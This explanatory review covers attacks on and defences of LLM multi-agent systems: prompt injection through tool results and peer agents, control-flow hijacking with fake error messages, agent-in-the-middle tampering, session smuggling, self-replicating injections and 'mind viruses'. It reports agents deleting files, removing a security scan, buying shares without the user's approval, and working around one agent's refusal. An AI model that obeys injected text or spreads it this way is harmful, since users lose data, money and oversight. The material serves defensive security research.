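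An attacker who controls one agent can learn the structure in another way. In *WebWeaver*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise which agent had written a message from its content and style. Its F1 score, which balances false identifications against missed ones, was between 0.88 and 0.98 on four datasets. When the compromised agent could also persuade its neighbours to forward their conversations, the reconstructed structures scored between 0.87 and 1.00. When the neighbours did not cooperate, a model that filled in the rest of the structure scored around 0.8.

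This attacker has much more access and information than an outsider. They own a participating agent, know which other agents take part and have collected sample conversations from a similar system. The closest real case is a partner organisation in a shared project. Xiong and colleagues did not test live collaborations, partly because of the risk to the people and research involved.

Defenders can also deliberately cause outsiders to infer the wrong structure. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection*, built a defence that leaves the real message routes unchanged but edits the reasoning that outsiders can obtain, so that it points to a false topology. This would mislead an honest outside tester as well as an attacker. Against this defence, the attack by Wu and colleagues had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68 on one family of systems,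 compared with 0.76 to 0.86 in the original tests on that family.

Both the attack and this defence work only if the outsider can see intermediate text. *Illusion* (2026), which proposes another defence, assumes that the attacker already has the messages between agents. If a system's final answers never reveal these messages, the similarity method has nothing to compare. Even a perfect diagram would show only which agents can influence which others, and a tester would still need to find out which agents hold credentials or can call dangerous tools.

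### An assessment of Amazon Bedrock

*When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, by Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a test of Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial service on which companies can build teams of agents. The testers acted as an ordinary user of the chatbot in a public demonstration application for managing energy use. The application has a supervisor, which is Amazon's name for the orchestrator, and three sub-agents for forecasting energy use, giving advice on solar panels and reducing peak demand.

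Bedrock has two operating modes, which put different hurdles in front of a request. In one, the supervisor handles every request and writes to the sub-agents itself. In the other, a router sends simple requests straight to a sub-agent and only complex ones to the supervisor. Unit 42 therefore began by finding out which mode was in use. It then identified the sub-agents, delivered instructions to a chosen one and tried to make it act on them. Apart from the initial reconnaissance, these stages correspond closely to the hurdles in the equation.

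Every stage worked. The supervisor had instructions not to disclose information about its agents, but it described their functions well enough for the testers to tell what each was for. The solar-panel agent paraphrased its own instructions, and the peak-demand agent described its tools along with their inputs and outputs. In the most serious demonstration, the solar-panel agent created a fraudulent support ticket that asked for a refund and free credits for the attacker.

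These successes depended on the configuration, in which Unit 42 had switched off Bedrock's guardrails and its preliminary check on user input. When it enabled the built-in guardrail against prompt attacks, all the demonstrated attacks failed. Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. These results count in the platform's favour, although the testers didn't report further attacks designed to get past the guardrail.

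The testers also knew more than a typical outsider. The application used Amazon's default prompt templates, which Unit 42 had studied and used to design its requests. Because Unit 42 owned the account, it could check the tool's log and confirm that the agent had submitted the ticket exactly as instructed. An outsider who sent the same request would have had only the chatbot's reply as evidence. The assessment gives examples but no success rates, so it shows that such a chain of steps can work on an unprotected application, but not how reliably.

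### Practising on a copy

A company can remove much of the guesswork by building a copy of its system that records what happens inside. The tester can then see which sub-agent each request reached, what text arrived and what the sub-agent did with it, and can estimate the three probabilities separately. They can also send the test text directly to the sub-agent to see how it responds without the orchestrator. An outside tester needs the company's cooperation for this, and the company may need cooperation from its provider. For instance, a copy running on xAI's hosted service would still return the sub-agents' messages in encrypted form.

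OpenAI has used this approach with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find prompt injections. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training by self-play, in which an attacker and a varied group of defenders improve against one another. The attacker earns a reward when its injection works, and a defender earns one for resisting the injection and finishing its original task. In each scenario, GPT-Red may change one tool result or a few unprivileged files. It usually sees the user's latest message and the content it will alter.

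GPT-Red can also test an attack on the defender a limited number of times before submitting it. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access, but after a trial GPT-Red sometimes sees everything the defender did, and often the probabilities the defender assigned to each token as well. This is far more than the yes or no that AgentVigil received. Such feedback appears to help, since in an experiment with a different attacking model, refining one attack over successive trials succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts.

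OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares GPT-Red with human testers on a replica of the injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, and the human testers found one in 13%.

The company then used GPT-Red to attack an AI-run vending machine, built by Andon Labs, in its own office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation of the agent, whose tool calls it could observe. It then used its refined attacks on the deployed agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the machine order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

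This shows that attacks developed on a good copy can work on the original system. But it is a single case, and OpenAI describes the system as one autonomous agent, so it doesn't test whether a copy can reproduce how a team of agents routes and rewrites messages.

In the ReMAS experiments, Jia and colleagues trained their tool on systems that ran on one model, Qwen3-8B, and then replaced that model with four others. The tool still reached the right sub-agent at least 99% of the time on average, but its success rate fell from 81% to between 48% and 64%. If this pattern is general, a copy of a system that runs on the wrong model could predict routing quite well but still give a poor estimate of what the sub-agent will do.

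Even a new version of the same company's model can change how often an attack works. One type of attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained against GPT-Red's attacks. A tester whose copy of a system still ran on GPT-5.1 would greatly overestimate how vulnerable the updated system is to this attack.

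Other differences are easier to overlook. The guardrail that decided the outcome on Bedrock is a setting, and a test copy can easily have the opposite setting. A fresh copy starts with an empty shared memory, while the live system may hold months of notes that its agents consult. A simulated email tool may accept every address when the real one blocks external addresses. If the orchestrator creates sub-agents as it works, the copy may create different ones than the live system would for the same request.

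An agent that belongs to another organisation is harder still to copy, because its workings are usually hidden. The tester can use a stand-in, but the result then depends on a guess about how much the real agent trusts the messages it receives.

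## Why does one agent obey another?

An agent usually obeys another because the software around it presents the other agent's message as a request from someone with the authority to make it. The message rarely records which parts came from the user and which came from a web page or a database, so the receiving agent has little information for checking the request.

### Three meanings of trust

Researchers use the word "trust" for at least three different things. In the applicant example, the orchestrator tells the notification agent to send Julie a summary on Slack. The notification agent can trust the content (the summary is accurate), the sender's identity (the message came from the orchestrator) or the sender's authority (the orchestrator is entitled to have this text sent to Julie).

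Who sent a message, whether it is accurate and whether the user authorised it are separate questions, and an agent can be right about one and wrong about another. An impostor could send an accurate summary, and the real orchestrator could send one full of mistakes. The real orchestrator could also ask for an accurate summary to be sent to a second address because it followed an instruction in an applicant's record. The sender would be genuine and the summary accurate, but the user would not have authorised the message.

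Systems that score messages for trustworthiness tend to judge their content. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents treat all incoming messages alike, and proposes scoring each one for factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and quality of writing. Simple classifiers compute these scores from a model's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each part of its input. Filtering messages by these scores made the test systems more robust to malicious messages. But none of the six scores covers whether the sender is allowed to give an instruction. An instruction to copy the summary to a second address could be relevant, clear and well written even if the sender had no authority to give it.

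Models also judge authority poorly. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which describes a platform for attacking agents in simulated workplaces, found that models treated a fake "partner directive" planted in a law firm's files just like a genuine one. Injections in the legal tests succeeded 3.6 times as often as those in the finance tests, which relied on web pages and succeeded 18% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted most of the legal injections that were openly harmful, but far fewer of those that looked like ordinary work steps. This fits the finding of Ye and colleagues that models judge a text by how it sounds.

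The apparent source of a claim affects whether a model accepts it. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models generally accepted wrong answers more often when the stated source was more authoritative, and that most gave more weight to a source's endorsement than to a user's. When the researchers removed the part of the models' internal activity that tracked the source's endorsement, agreement with a wrong source fell by roughly 65 to 80 percentage points in three model families.

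Common designs merge content, identity and authority when one agent hands work to another. The notification agent treats the orchestrator as its user, and developers train models to follow their users' instructions, so whatever the orchestrator sends carries the user's authority. That includes the pasted database text, which is no longer labelled as a tool's output. If the notification agent had read the applicant's record itself, it might have treated the text as untrusted data, but it receives the text inside a trusted instruction. This problem is called boundary laundering. Any sub-agents the notification agent creates may inherit the same instruction.

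### When a peer asks

The best-known evidence that agents obey each other too readily comes from Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by trying to make agents install malware that would give an attacker control of the computer.

The researchers delivered the harmful command in three ways. In the direct test, a user typed it to an agent that could run commands in a terminal. In the retrieval test, the researchers hid it in a document that an agent with a terminal looked up while answering an innocent question. In the peer test, an agent without a terminal read the document and asked a second agent, which had a terminal, to run the command.

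In the current version of the paper, direct injection worked on 17 of the 18 models (94.4%), retrieved injection on 15 (83.3%) and the peer request on all 18. The first version, from July 2025, covered 17 models and reported 41.2%, 52.9% and 82.4% respectively.

Each percentage is the share of models that were vulnerable, not the share of attempts that succeeded. Lupinacci and colleagues ran six prompts up to three times each and called a model vulnerable if any run succeeded. Their detailed results show how many of the six prompts worked on each model, and the last row gives the totals.

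| Model | Direct | Retrieved | Peer request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| All 18 models | 74% | 58% | 81% |

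By this count, the peer request still succeeded most often, but only modestly more often than direct injection. The difference came mostly from models that resisted other attacks well, such as the two Claude models and Llama 4. Models such as GPT-4o-mini already obeyed almost everything, so a peer request could add little.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. But their experiment changed more than the sender. In the direct and retrieval tests, the command came with pushy text, such as an order to ignore everything the model knew about a subject, which may itself have made the models suspicious. In the peer test, the second agent received the bare command, and its system prompt told it that other agents would call on it to complete operations. To isolate the effect of the sender, researchers would need to test the same agent with the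 same bare command from a user.

A smaller test with restricted tools also suggests that trust in peers is only part of the explanation. Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the terminal with a tool that checks whether a computer at a given address responds, and tried the attacks on GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Direct and retrieved injections still worked, because the models passed the tool an address with the harmful command attached. The peer request failed on all three, because the second agent extracted the address and ignored the rest. It succeeded on all three again when the tool was a file-search program that can also run commands. The paper sums up this behaviour as "capability implies permission", because the agents were apparently willing to do whatever their tools allowed.

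Sub-agents may also comply because they can't tell what a task is for. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tests an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface. The agent always refused dangerous tasks when it worked alone, but almost never did as part of CoAct-1, a multi-agent system. The researchers hypothesize that the orchestrator splits the job into small steps, none of which reveals the danger. In one example, a model that received only the separate steps downloaded and ran a malicious script. If this explanation is right, it matters little who sent the steps, so confirming the sender's identity wouldn't help.

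Lupinacci and colleagues also told their agents to work "efficiently and securely" but gave them almost no other security instructions. Stricter instructions can make a large difference. In the main test in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), 15 models worked under a restrictive policy and received prompts that pushed them towards a tool call that conflicted with it. They made that call in 1.76% of responses. The exception was GPT-4.1-mini, which averaged 24% and ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the prompt. The test measured how often models obeyed a policy rather than how much they trusted a peer, but it shows that a rate measured with a minimal prompt may not carry over to a system with stricter rules.

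No one seems to have directly retested the peer request on newer models. In the closest recent work, *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite direction, in which an orchestrator decides whether to act on a sub-agent's advice. They tested eight orchestrators, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. Each had four sub-agents, one of which had a risky goal, such as following an injected instruction. The researchers could change a sub-agent's displayed name, tier or model family without changing the underlying model.

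The orchestrator obtained the risky response nearly three times as often when the family labels were swapped, so that an outside model appeared to belong to the orchestrator's own family and vice versa. In one run, a sub-agent with a false family label was assigned to free disk space and ran a poisoned clean-up tool that deleted every cache directory before another sub-agent checked the work. Even when the orchestrator had to consult all four sub-agents, a safer response was available 84% of the time but determined the outcome only 25% of the time.

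When another sub-agent contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrators still acted on it in 72% of cases, averaged over 16 combinations of orchestrator and surrounding software. Mao and colleagues count 760 runs, out of 27,826 valid ones, in which the risky sub-agent kept its influence despite a contradiction, so contradictions must have been uncommon and the average covers a small part of the data. Acting on the advice didn't always lead to damage. Kimi-K3 running under the OpenCode software acted on it in 92% of these cases, but that combination had the lowest harm score of the 16.

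Mao and colleagues tried three defences, and hiding the identity labels helped most consistently. This would make sense if the labels gave sub-agents unearned authority. Checking before acting helped only when the surrounding software passed enough evidence back to the orchestrator.

### Turning trust up and down

If unearned trust is dangerous, a designer might have agents trust each other less. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) examined the drawbacks of this in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. In each scenario, one agent holds sensitive information and another asks for help that requires some of it. For example, a project manager's agent might need the total of a team's salaries but not each person's name and pay.

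The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. They ran 1,488 conversations across 19 scenarios, using four model backends and three agent frameworks. Their main measure, the over-exposure rate, is the share of conversations whose final output contains anything beyond the minimum needed for the task. A second measure, authorisation drift, is how much that rate changes with the trust level.

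Agents with more trust completed more tasks but also disclosed more information than the tasks needed (over-exposure). In a scenario about repairing an underwater module, the agent withheld an access code at low trust and often shared all or part of it at high trust. The size of the effect varied between models and frameworks. Splitting a secret so that no one agent could reveal all of it reduced over-exposure, as did adding a guardian agent to supervise disclosures.

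Part of this result follows from how Xu and colleagues defined trust. Their trust setting changed how readily the agent refused or verified a request and how much detail it added to its answers. An agent that refuses less and adds more detail will almost inevitably disclose more. The experiment therefore shows the effect of loosening these controls, but it doesn't show that agents disclose more because they have come to trust each other. The 1,488 conversations also include only a handful for each combination of scenario, trust level, model and framework.

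*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, October 2026) proposes keeping the benefits of trust by tying agents' permissions to it. The system gives each agent separate scores for factual reliability, behaviour, adherence to its role, social accountability and compliance with institutional rules. It updates these scores after each interaction and combines them into an overall score. An agent may use a tool only while its overall score and any required individual scores stay above set thresholds.

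Failures count for more than successes. If an agent passes a check with probability ρ and the system weights each failure ω times as heavily as a success, its score for that check settles at

T = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ))

With ω = 3, an agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at a score of 0.75, and one that passes 30% settles at about 0.13. A low factual score also pulls down the scores that depend on it, so an agent can't make up for confident falsehoods by being agreeable.

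Nipu and colleagues prove that the overall score can't exceed the factual score multiplied by a constant, which depends on the settings. With five equally weighted scores, the constant is 5 under a mild setting and about 1.5 under a stricter one that gives more influence to the weakest score. If the factual score falls to 0.13, the mild setting guarantees only that the system will withdraw permissions with thresholds above about 0.63, while the stricter setting guarantees this for thresholds above about 0.19.

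The evidence consists of these proofs and a numerical simulation, in which the system withdrew a compromised agent's permissions within a few interactions. The proposal assumes that some check can detect when an agent has become unreliable, which is the main difficulty in practice. It also works better for an agent whose behaviour worsens gradually than for an honest one that relays a single injected instruction. An attacker may need only one harmful request to succeed, and an orchestrator with months of good behaviour would still have a high score when it passed on its first.

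### Sending work to a more powerful agent

An attacker can also exploit how an orchestrator decides what to do next. In control-flow hijacking, outside content leads the orchestrator to send work to an agent that can do something dangerous. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, demonstrated this on the open-source frameworks AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT.

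In the simplest example, a user asks the system to show the contents of a file. The orchestrator gives the task to an agent that can read files but not run them. The file contains a fake error message about needing to run the file to gain access. The reading agent reports the error as real, and the orchestrator handles it like any other obstacle, by having an agent that can run code run the file. This gives the attacker control of the computer.

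The attack works because orchestrators depend on status reports, error messages and other information about how the work is going, which Triedman and colleagues call metadata. An orchestrator may treat the contents of a web page with caution yet accept a sub-agent's report that the page failed to load. The sub-agent is the confused deputy here, because it unintentionally turns the attacker's text into a report that the orchestrator trusts.

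Triedman and colleagues found that a malicious web page made the multi-agent systems they tested run harmful code 45% to 64% of the time, averaged across models, and every time for some combinations of model and orchestrator. Indirect injections from earlier research almost never achieved this in the same systems. The attack worked even when the individual agents largely resisted ordinary injections.

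A refusal by one agent didn't always stop the system. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The agent that browsed files then wrote an example of such code with a warning not to run it, and a third agent ran it. In a CrewAI run, the orchestrator recognised that running the file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely. It created a harmless dummy file and read that instead, then recognised that this wasn't what the user wanted and ran the original.

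One possible defence is to have another model check whether each step serves the user's request. In *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Jha, Triedman and colleagues showed that attacks can get past such checks even when the checker is an advanced model. Working around an error is often a sensible way to finish a job, so the checker can mistake a harmful workaround for a helpful one. The checker may also see only part of what has happened so far.

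Their alternative, ControlValve, generates a graph of which agents may call which others, adds rules for each call and blocks any run that breaks either. The aim is control-flow integrity, meaning that only trusted input decides which calls are possible and in what order. If the user asked only to see a file, the graph can leave out the agent that runs code, and then no error message could cause that agent to be called. The graph helps less when the task needs the dangerous agent. A request to download and run a program requires the same sequence of calls whether the program is safe or malicious, so the defence then depends on the rules for each call.

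### Messages changed on the way

In control-flow hijacking, every agent accurately reports what it read. Other attacks tamper with the messages between agents. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle, in which the attacker can intercept and alter everything sent to one agent but has no control over the agent itself or any other part of the system. This attack is most plausible when agents run on different servers and exchange messages over a network.

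The attacker uses a language model to read the intercepted messages and write instructions that suit the victim's role. After each exchange, this model assesses how well its earlier instructions worked and revises them. The victim's messages then spread the effects to the other agents.

He, Lin and colleagues tried to make systems running on GPT-4o refuse every request, give answers altered in a set way, or add a function to their code that scanned the user's files. The attack succeeded more than 40% of the time in every setting and more than 70% in most. It added the file-scanning function at least 73% of the time, perhaps because the function didn't interfere with the program the user wanted.

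The attack's success at altering answers depended heavily on how the agents were connected. On biology questions in AutoGen, it succeeded 93.1% of the time in a chain and 40.7% in a tree. In the three-agent chain, the victim was the middle agent, so the final agent received messages only from the victim. In a tree, the agents that combine the answers also receive messages from agents the attacker hasn't reached, which probably makes an odd answer easier to notice.

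An attacker doesn't need to intercept messages if the victim's agent contacts the attacker's agent. In 2025 Unit 42 described such an attack on A2A connections, called agent session smuggling. A2A allows two agents to exchange several messages in one session, so a malicious agent can insert extra requests before it returns the requested answer. In Unit 42's demonstration, a malicious research assistant got a financial assistant to reveal its instructions and conversation history, and to buy shares without the user's approval. Nobody forged or altered a message, and the financial assistant correctly identified the research assistant, but it accepted requests that the research assistant wasn't entitled to make.

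### What signatures, permissions and boundary checks achieve

Cryptographic signatures are the standard protection against forged and altered messages. They let the recipient's software confirm that a message came from the holder of a secret key and hasn't changed since it was signed. Signatures would stop Agent-in-the-Middle unless the attacker had the key. They wouldn't prevent session smuggling, because the malicious agent can sign its own messages, or control-flow hijacking, because an honest agent would sign the false error report.

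A signature proves who sent a message but not that its content is safe. Brito and Baquero's check on KV caches has the same limit.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested signatures together with three other defences. They built a system of six agents for analysing financial documents and attacked it through 14 routes, with 50 injections per route. Each signed message carried a provenance record naming the agent that wrote it, its task and the earlier contributors. They checked messages at each agent's boundary for malformed content, hidden instructions and excessive length. Each agent could use only the tools its role required, and a monitoring agent watched for unusual patterns of communication.

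The table shows how often attacks succeeded with each defence alone and with all four together. Attacks on coordination try to mislead the orchestrator about where to send work, how to combine results or when to stop.

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
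| Checks at each boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Permissions per role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring of communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

With all four defences, the overall attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. No single defence did well in every column, which supports combining them, and the delay was small, about a quarter of a second on a workflow that took 4.8 seconds. Some of the figures are hard to reconcile, though. The success rates with all four defences average about 3.2% over the 14 routes, not 4.2%. The boundary checks also covered every message that entered or left an agent, yet made no difference to attacks through messages between agents.

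The explanation also doesn't account for the full drop from 31% to 2.8% for signed messages. Paul and Nandy say that signing stops three of the four routes through messages between agents. The fourth, in which an agent's long replies push the recipient's instructions out of its context, succeeded 28% of the time without the defences. If signing didn't affect that route, the average for the four would be at least 7%. They also say that signing stops the route in which a compromised agent puts instructions in its own replies, but that agent's software would sign those replies too. The provenance record might help here if the recipient's software used it to reject text that had passed through an untrusted source.

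A determined attacker would also challenge the defences more than this test did. Paul and Nandy refined their injections to get past the agents' prompts but didn't adapt them to the four defences. They cite a review in which attackers who did adapt succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences. But they ran each attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest success rate of the three, so the rate might be lower for a system running on just one of these models. All three models date from 2024, and results for current ones could be better or worse.

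Permissions set for each role still apply after an attacker has deceived an agent. Paul and Nandy enforced them outside the models, and no attack in their tests got an agent to use a tool outside its role. But an attacker can still misuse the tools an agent needs for its role. In the applicant example, the notification agent needs permission to send messages on Slack, and that permission covers both the summary Julie should receive and a confidential record that an injected instruction has added to it. Limiting the agent to approved recipients wouldn't prevent this leak, because Julie would be one of them.

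## How does an injected instruction spread from agent to agent?

An injected instruction can spread to other agents in four ways, and one attack can use several of them. In the applicant example, suppose one applicant has planted an instruction in their database record.

- Relay: an agent passes the text on as part of its ordinary work. The database agent returns the record because the orchestrator asked for all the records.
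- Replication: the text causes its own copying. The planted instruction tells whichever agent reads it to repeat the whole passage in its next message.
- Persistence: the text survives in memory or a file. If the orchestrator saves the records to shared memory, an agent can read the instruction there a week later, after someone has deleted the original record.
- Inheritance: a newly created sub-agent receives the text from its parent. If the orchestrator gives a new sub-agent a copy of the conversation so far, the copy includes the record.

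Only replication requires the injected text to include an instruction to copy it. The other three result from how the system handles text, so they can spread an injection even if its author never thought about other agents.

### From Morris II to Prompt Infection

In March 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi presented Morris II, a prompt that could spread between AI email assistants. An assistant that read an email containing the prompt repeated it in its own output, which could carry it to another user's assistant. Elgan reports in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* that the researchers tested the prompt on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open-source model LLaVA, and that it was named after the Morris worm of 1988, which spread across the early internet.

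Each of those assistants worked alone for its own user. In *Agent Smith*, published the same year, Gu and colleagues used a malicious image to attack large simulated populations of agents. Lee and Tiwari (2024) argue in *Prompt Infection* that this attack did not self-replicate, and they set out to show that an injection can replicate in ordinary text between agents that share a task.

The injected prompt has four parts. One makes the agent abandon its original job, and another assigns tasks according to each agent's role and tools. A third is a shared note where each agent adds what it has collected. The last tells the agent to copy the entire prompt into its message to the next agent. In a data theft, for example, an agent that reads web pages picks up the prompt, a database agent adds internal records to the note, and a coding agent writes a program that sends the note to the attacker.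 In attacks that target the user, such as a scam, the final agent leaves out the copying step, so the user never sees the prompt.

Lee and Tiwari tested this on chains of agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Under "global messaging", every agent saw the full message history. Under "local messaging", each agent saw only part of the history, from the agents before it. For comparison, they used an injection that told the first agent to state the malicious instruction but contained no instruction to copy it further.

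With global messaging, where every agent reads the full history, replication raised the success of scams, malware links and manipulated content by 14% on GPT-4o and 209% on GPT-3.5, compared with a simpler injection that doesn't copy itself. For data theft, replication helped only in systems of three agents. In larger systems, the simpler injection did about 8% better, perhaps because agents made mistakes when copying the long replicating prompt. With local messaging, where agents see little of each other's conversations, the replicating prompt succeeded about 20% less often than with global messaging, but the simpler injection rarely got past the second agent. Replication therefore matters most with local messaging, because with global messaging every agent sees the injection anyway.

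GPT-4o was easier to attack than GPT-3.5, although it was better at recognising attacks. When an attack failed, GPT-4o had usually ignored it, whereas GPT-3.5 had more often tried to comply and made a mistake, such as copying only part of the prompt. Once it accepts an injected instruction, a more capable model passes it on more reliably.

In a second experiment, Lee and Tiwari simulated a town whose agents talked in random pairs, and replaced one agent's system prompt with the infectious one. On average, the infection reached every agent by turn 4.7 in a town of 10 and by about turn 11 in a town of 50. This is fairly close to the fastest possible spread. When agents talk in pairs, the number infected can at most double each turn, so reaching all 50 would take at least about six turns.

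To keep spreading, the infectious prompt had to stay among the memories that agents recalled. Each agent could recall only three at a time, and the software chose them partly by an importance score that a model assigned on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-4o normally gave the prompt a 1.9, and the infection died out within a few turns. When Lee and Tiwari added an instruction to give it a high score, GPT-4o gave it a 10 every time, and the prompt spread through the town.

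One proposed defence, LLM Tagging, puts the sending agent's name in front of each message to distinguish it from a user's request. Tagging alone reduced attack success by only 5%. Models can follow injected text even when its source is labelled. Only 3% of attacks succeeded when tagging was combined with an instruction never to modify the user's request, and none succeeded when it was combined with special symbols that mark off agents' text.

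Used alone, those symbols at first stopped every attack. Lee and Tiwari then found that a simple change to the infectious prompt let 76% of attacks succeed. They acknowledge that automatically generated attacks might defeat tagging as well.

Models have become better at resisting injections since 2024. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cut failures on its hardest direct-injection benchmark to a sixth. In a simulated marketplace, Microsoft found Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly immune to injections that worked on GPT-4o. But agents now have more places to store an instruction, such as memory files they read at the start of each session, and many can create sub-agents. Attackers also no longer have to write their prompts by hand, since a model such as GPT-Red can search for ones that work.

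### The arithmetic of spread

Two calculations with invented numbers help in reading the experiments. Suppose an instruction has an 80% chance of passing each hop in a chain, where a hop is one transfer from an agent to the next. If the hops are independent, its chance of crossing five of them is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

This attack would look strong in a test of any single hop, but it would fail to reach the end of the chain two times in three.

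The hops may well not be independent, particularly if every agent runs on the same model. In the extreme case, the model always passes on 80% of injections because of how they are worded and always stops the other 20%. The success rate at a single hop is still 80%, but 80% of injections also cross all five. Testing each hop separately can't distinguish this system from the first one.

In the second calculation, each infected agent contacts three others. If each contact has a 0.4 chance of infecting the recipient, an infected agent produces 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 new infections on average, and the spread tends to grow. At a chance of 0.3, the average is 0.9, and the spread tends to die out. This assumes that the network is very large, every contact is with a new agent, all agents are equally susceptible, and each infected agent passes the instruction on in only one round.

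"Tends to" covers a lot of luck. Even at an average of 1.2, most outbreaks that start from one agent die out. If q is the chance of dying out, then

q = (0.6 + 0.4q)³

because each of the three contacts either resists (0.6) or becomes infected and starts a branch that itself dies out (0.4q). The solution below 1 is q ≈ 0.56. A tester who plants one injection and watches it fade has therefore learned little about whether the next one will. And at an average of 0.9, where every outbreak eventually ends, it infects 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 agents on average before it does, counting the first. That would be all the agents many companies have.

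Real systems break these assumptions. Small teams soon run out of agents that haven't seen the instruction. An agent that keeps a copy in memory can pass it on again days later. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, found that agents mostly reworded a malicious instruction before passing it on, so the next agent usually received a slightly different text. They also note that an agent's behaviour can shift after it receives several similar or contradictory messages, and some agents in their experiments warned the others. A single infection probability can't represent any of this, and a figure measured in one system shouldn't be used in the formula for another.

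### Self-replication in newer models

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI published a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the finding to 27 June. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026), a Chinese trade-press account of the post, explains that OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red's attacks at the time. OpenAI had added the goal that an injection must also make the target model repeat it in an output that others could read, and GPT-Red found injections that did so.

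In the simplest example, a user asks an assistant to answer an email and book a training session. The email contains a hidden instruction to reply in Spanish and quote the whole email at the end, supposedly so that a scheduling system can index it. The assistant does both, so its reply contains the hidden instruction. Quoting an email in a reply is normal, which may be why the request to do so didn't look suspicious.

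Other attacks did more damage. A fake system warning in a dataset led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. Another injection, disguised as a note left over from shortening the agent's context, led the agent to remove a security scan from a build script. In Slack, a series of messages that each seemed relevant gradually drew an agent away from its task, until it sent the attacker's messages and reposted the injection. The email and file attacks worked on research versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack attack on the larger GPT-5.5.

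These agents all used simulated tools, and OpenAI observed no effects outside the simulation. Cross points out that the published examples show one agent reproducing an injection, but never a second agent reading that copy and reproducing it again. The examples therefore show that the first copy is possible, but they don't provide a probability for the later hops in the earlier arithmetic. OpenAI has made self-replication a regular goal in GPT-Red's training and expects future models to resist it better.

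*Mind Viruses*, an August 2026 preprint by Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, follows an idea over several hops between agents. They define a "mind virus" as an idea or goal that makes an agent act in ways that pass it to other agents. One of their experiments used six coding agents that shared a project, a set of files and a messaging tool. The researchers gave one agent a system prompt that contained the virus and allowed it only to send messages. They developed the prompts by a kind of artificial evolution, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote them and the researchers scored each version by how well it spread.

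At the end of a run, each agent learned that its context was about to disappear and that it could write to its memory file one last time. A judging model scored the file from 0 to 3, and only agents with a 3, whose notes clearly advocated the idea, counted as infected. This strict test can miss agents that took up an idea without writing it down. DeepSeek V3.2 never recorded one of the ideas in memory, apparently because it handled the memory file poorly.

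A virus that promoted the supremacy of AI over humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen 3.5 model, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Viruses that promoted harmless ideas spread more widely, and they could still stop agents from doing their job. In one run, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that was supposed to be writing code took up whale conservation instead and started a project to map underwater microphones.

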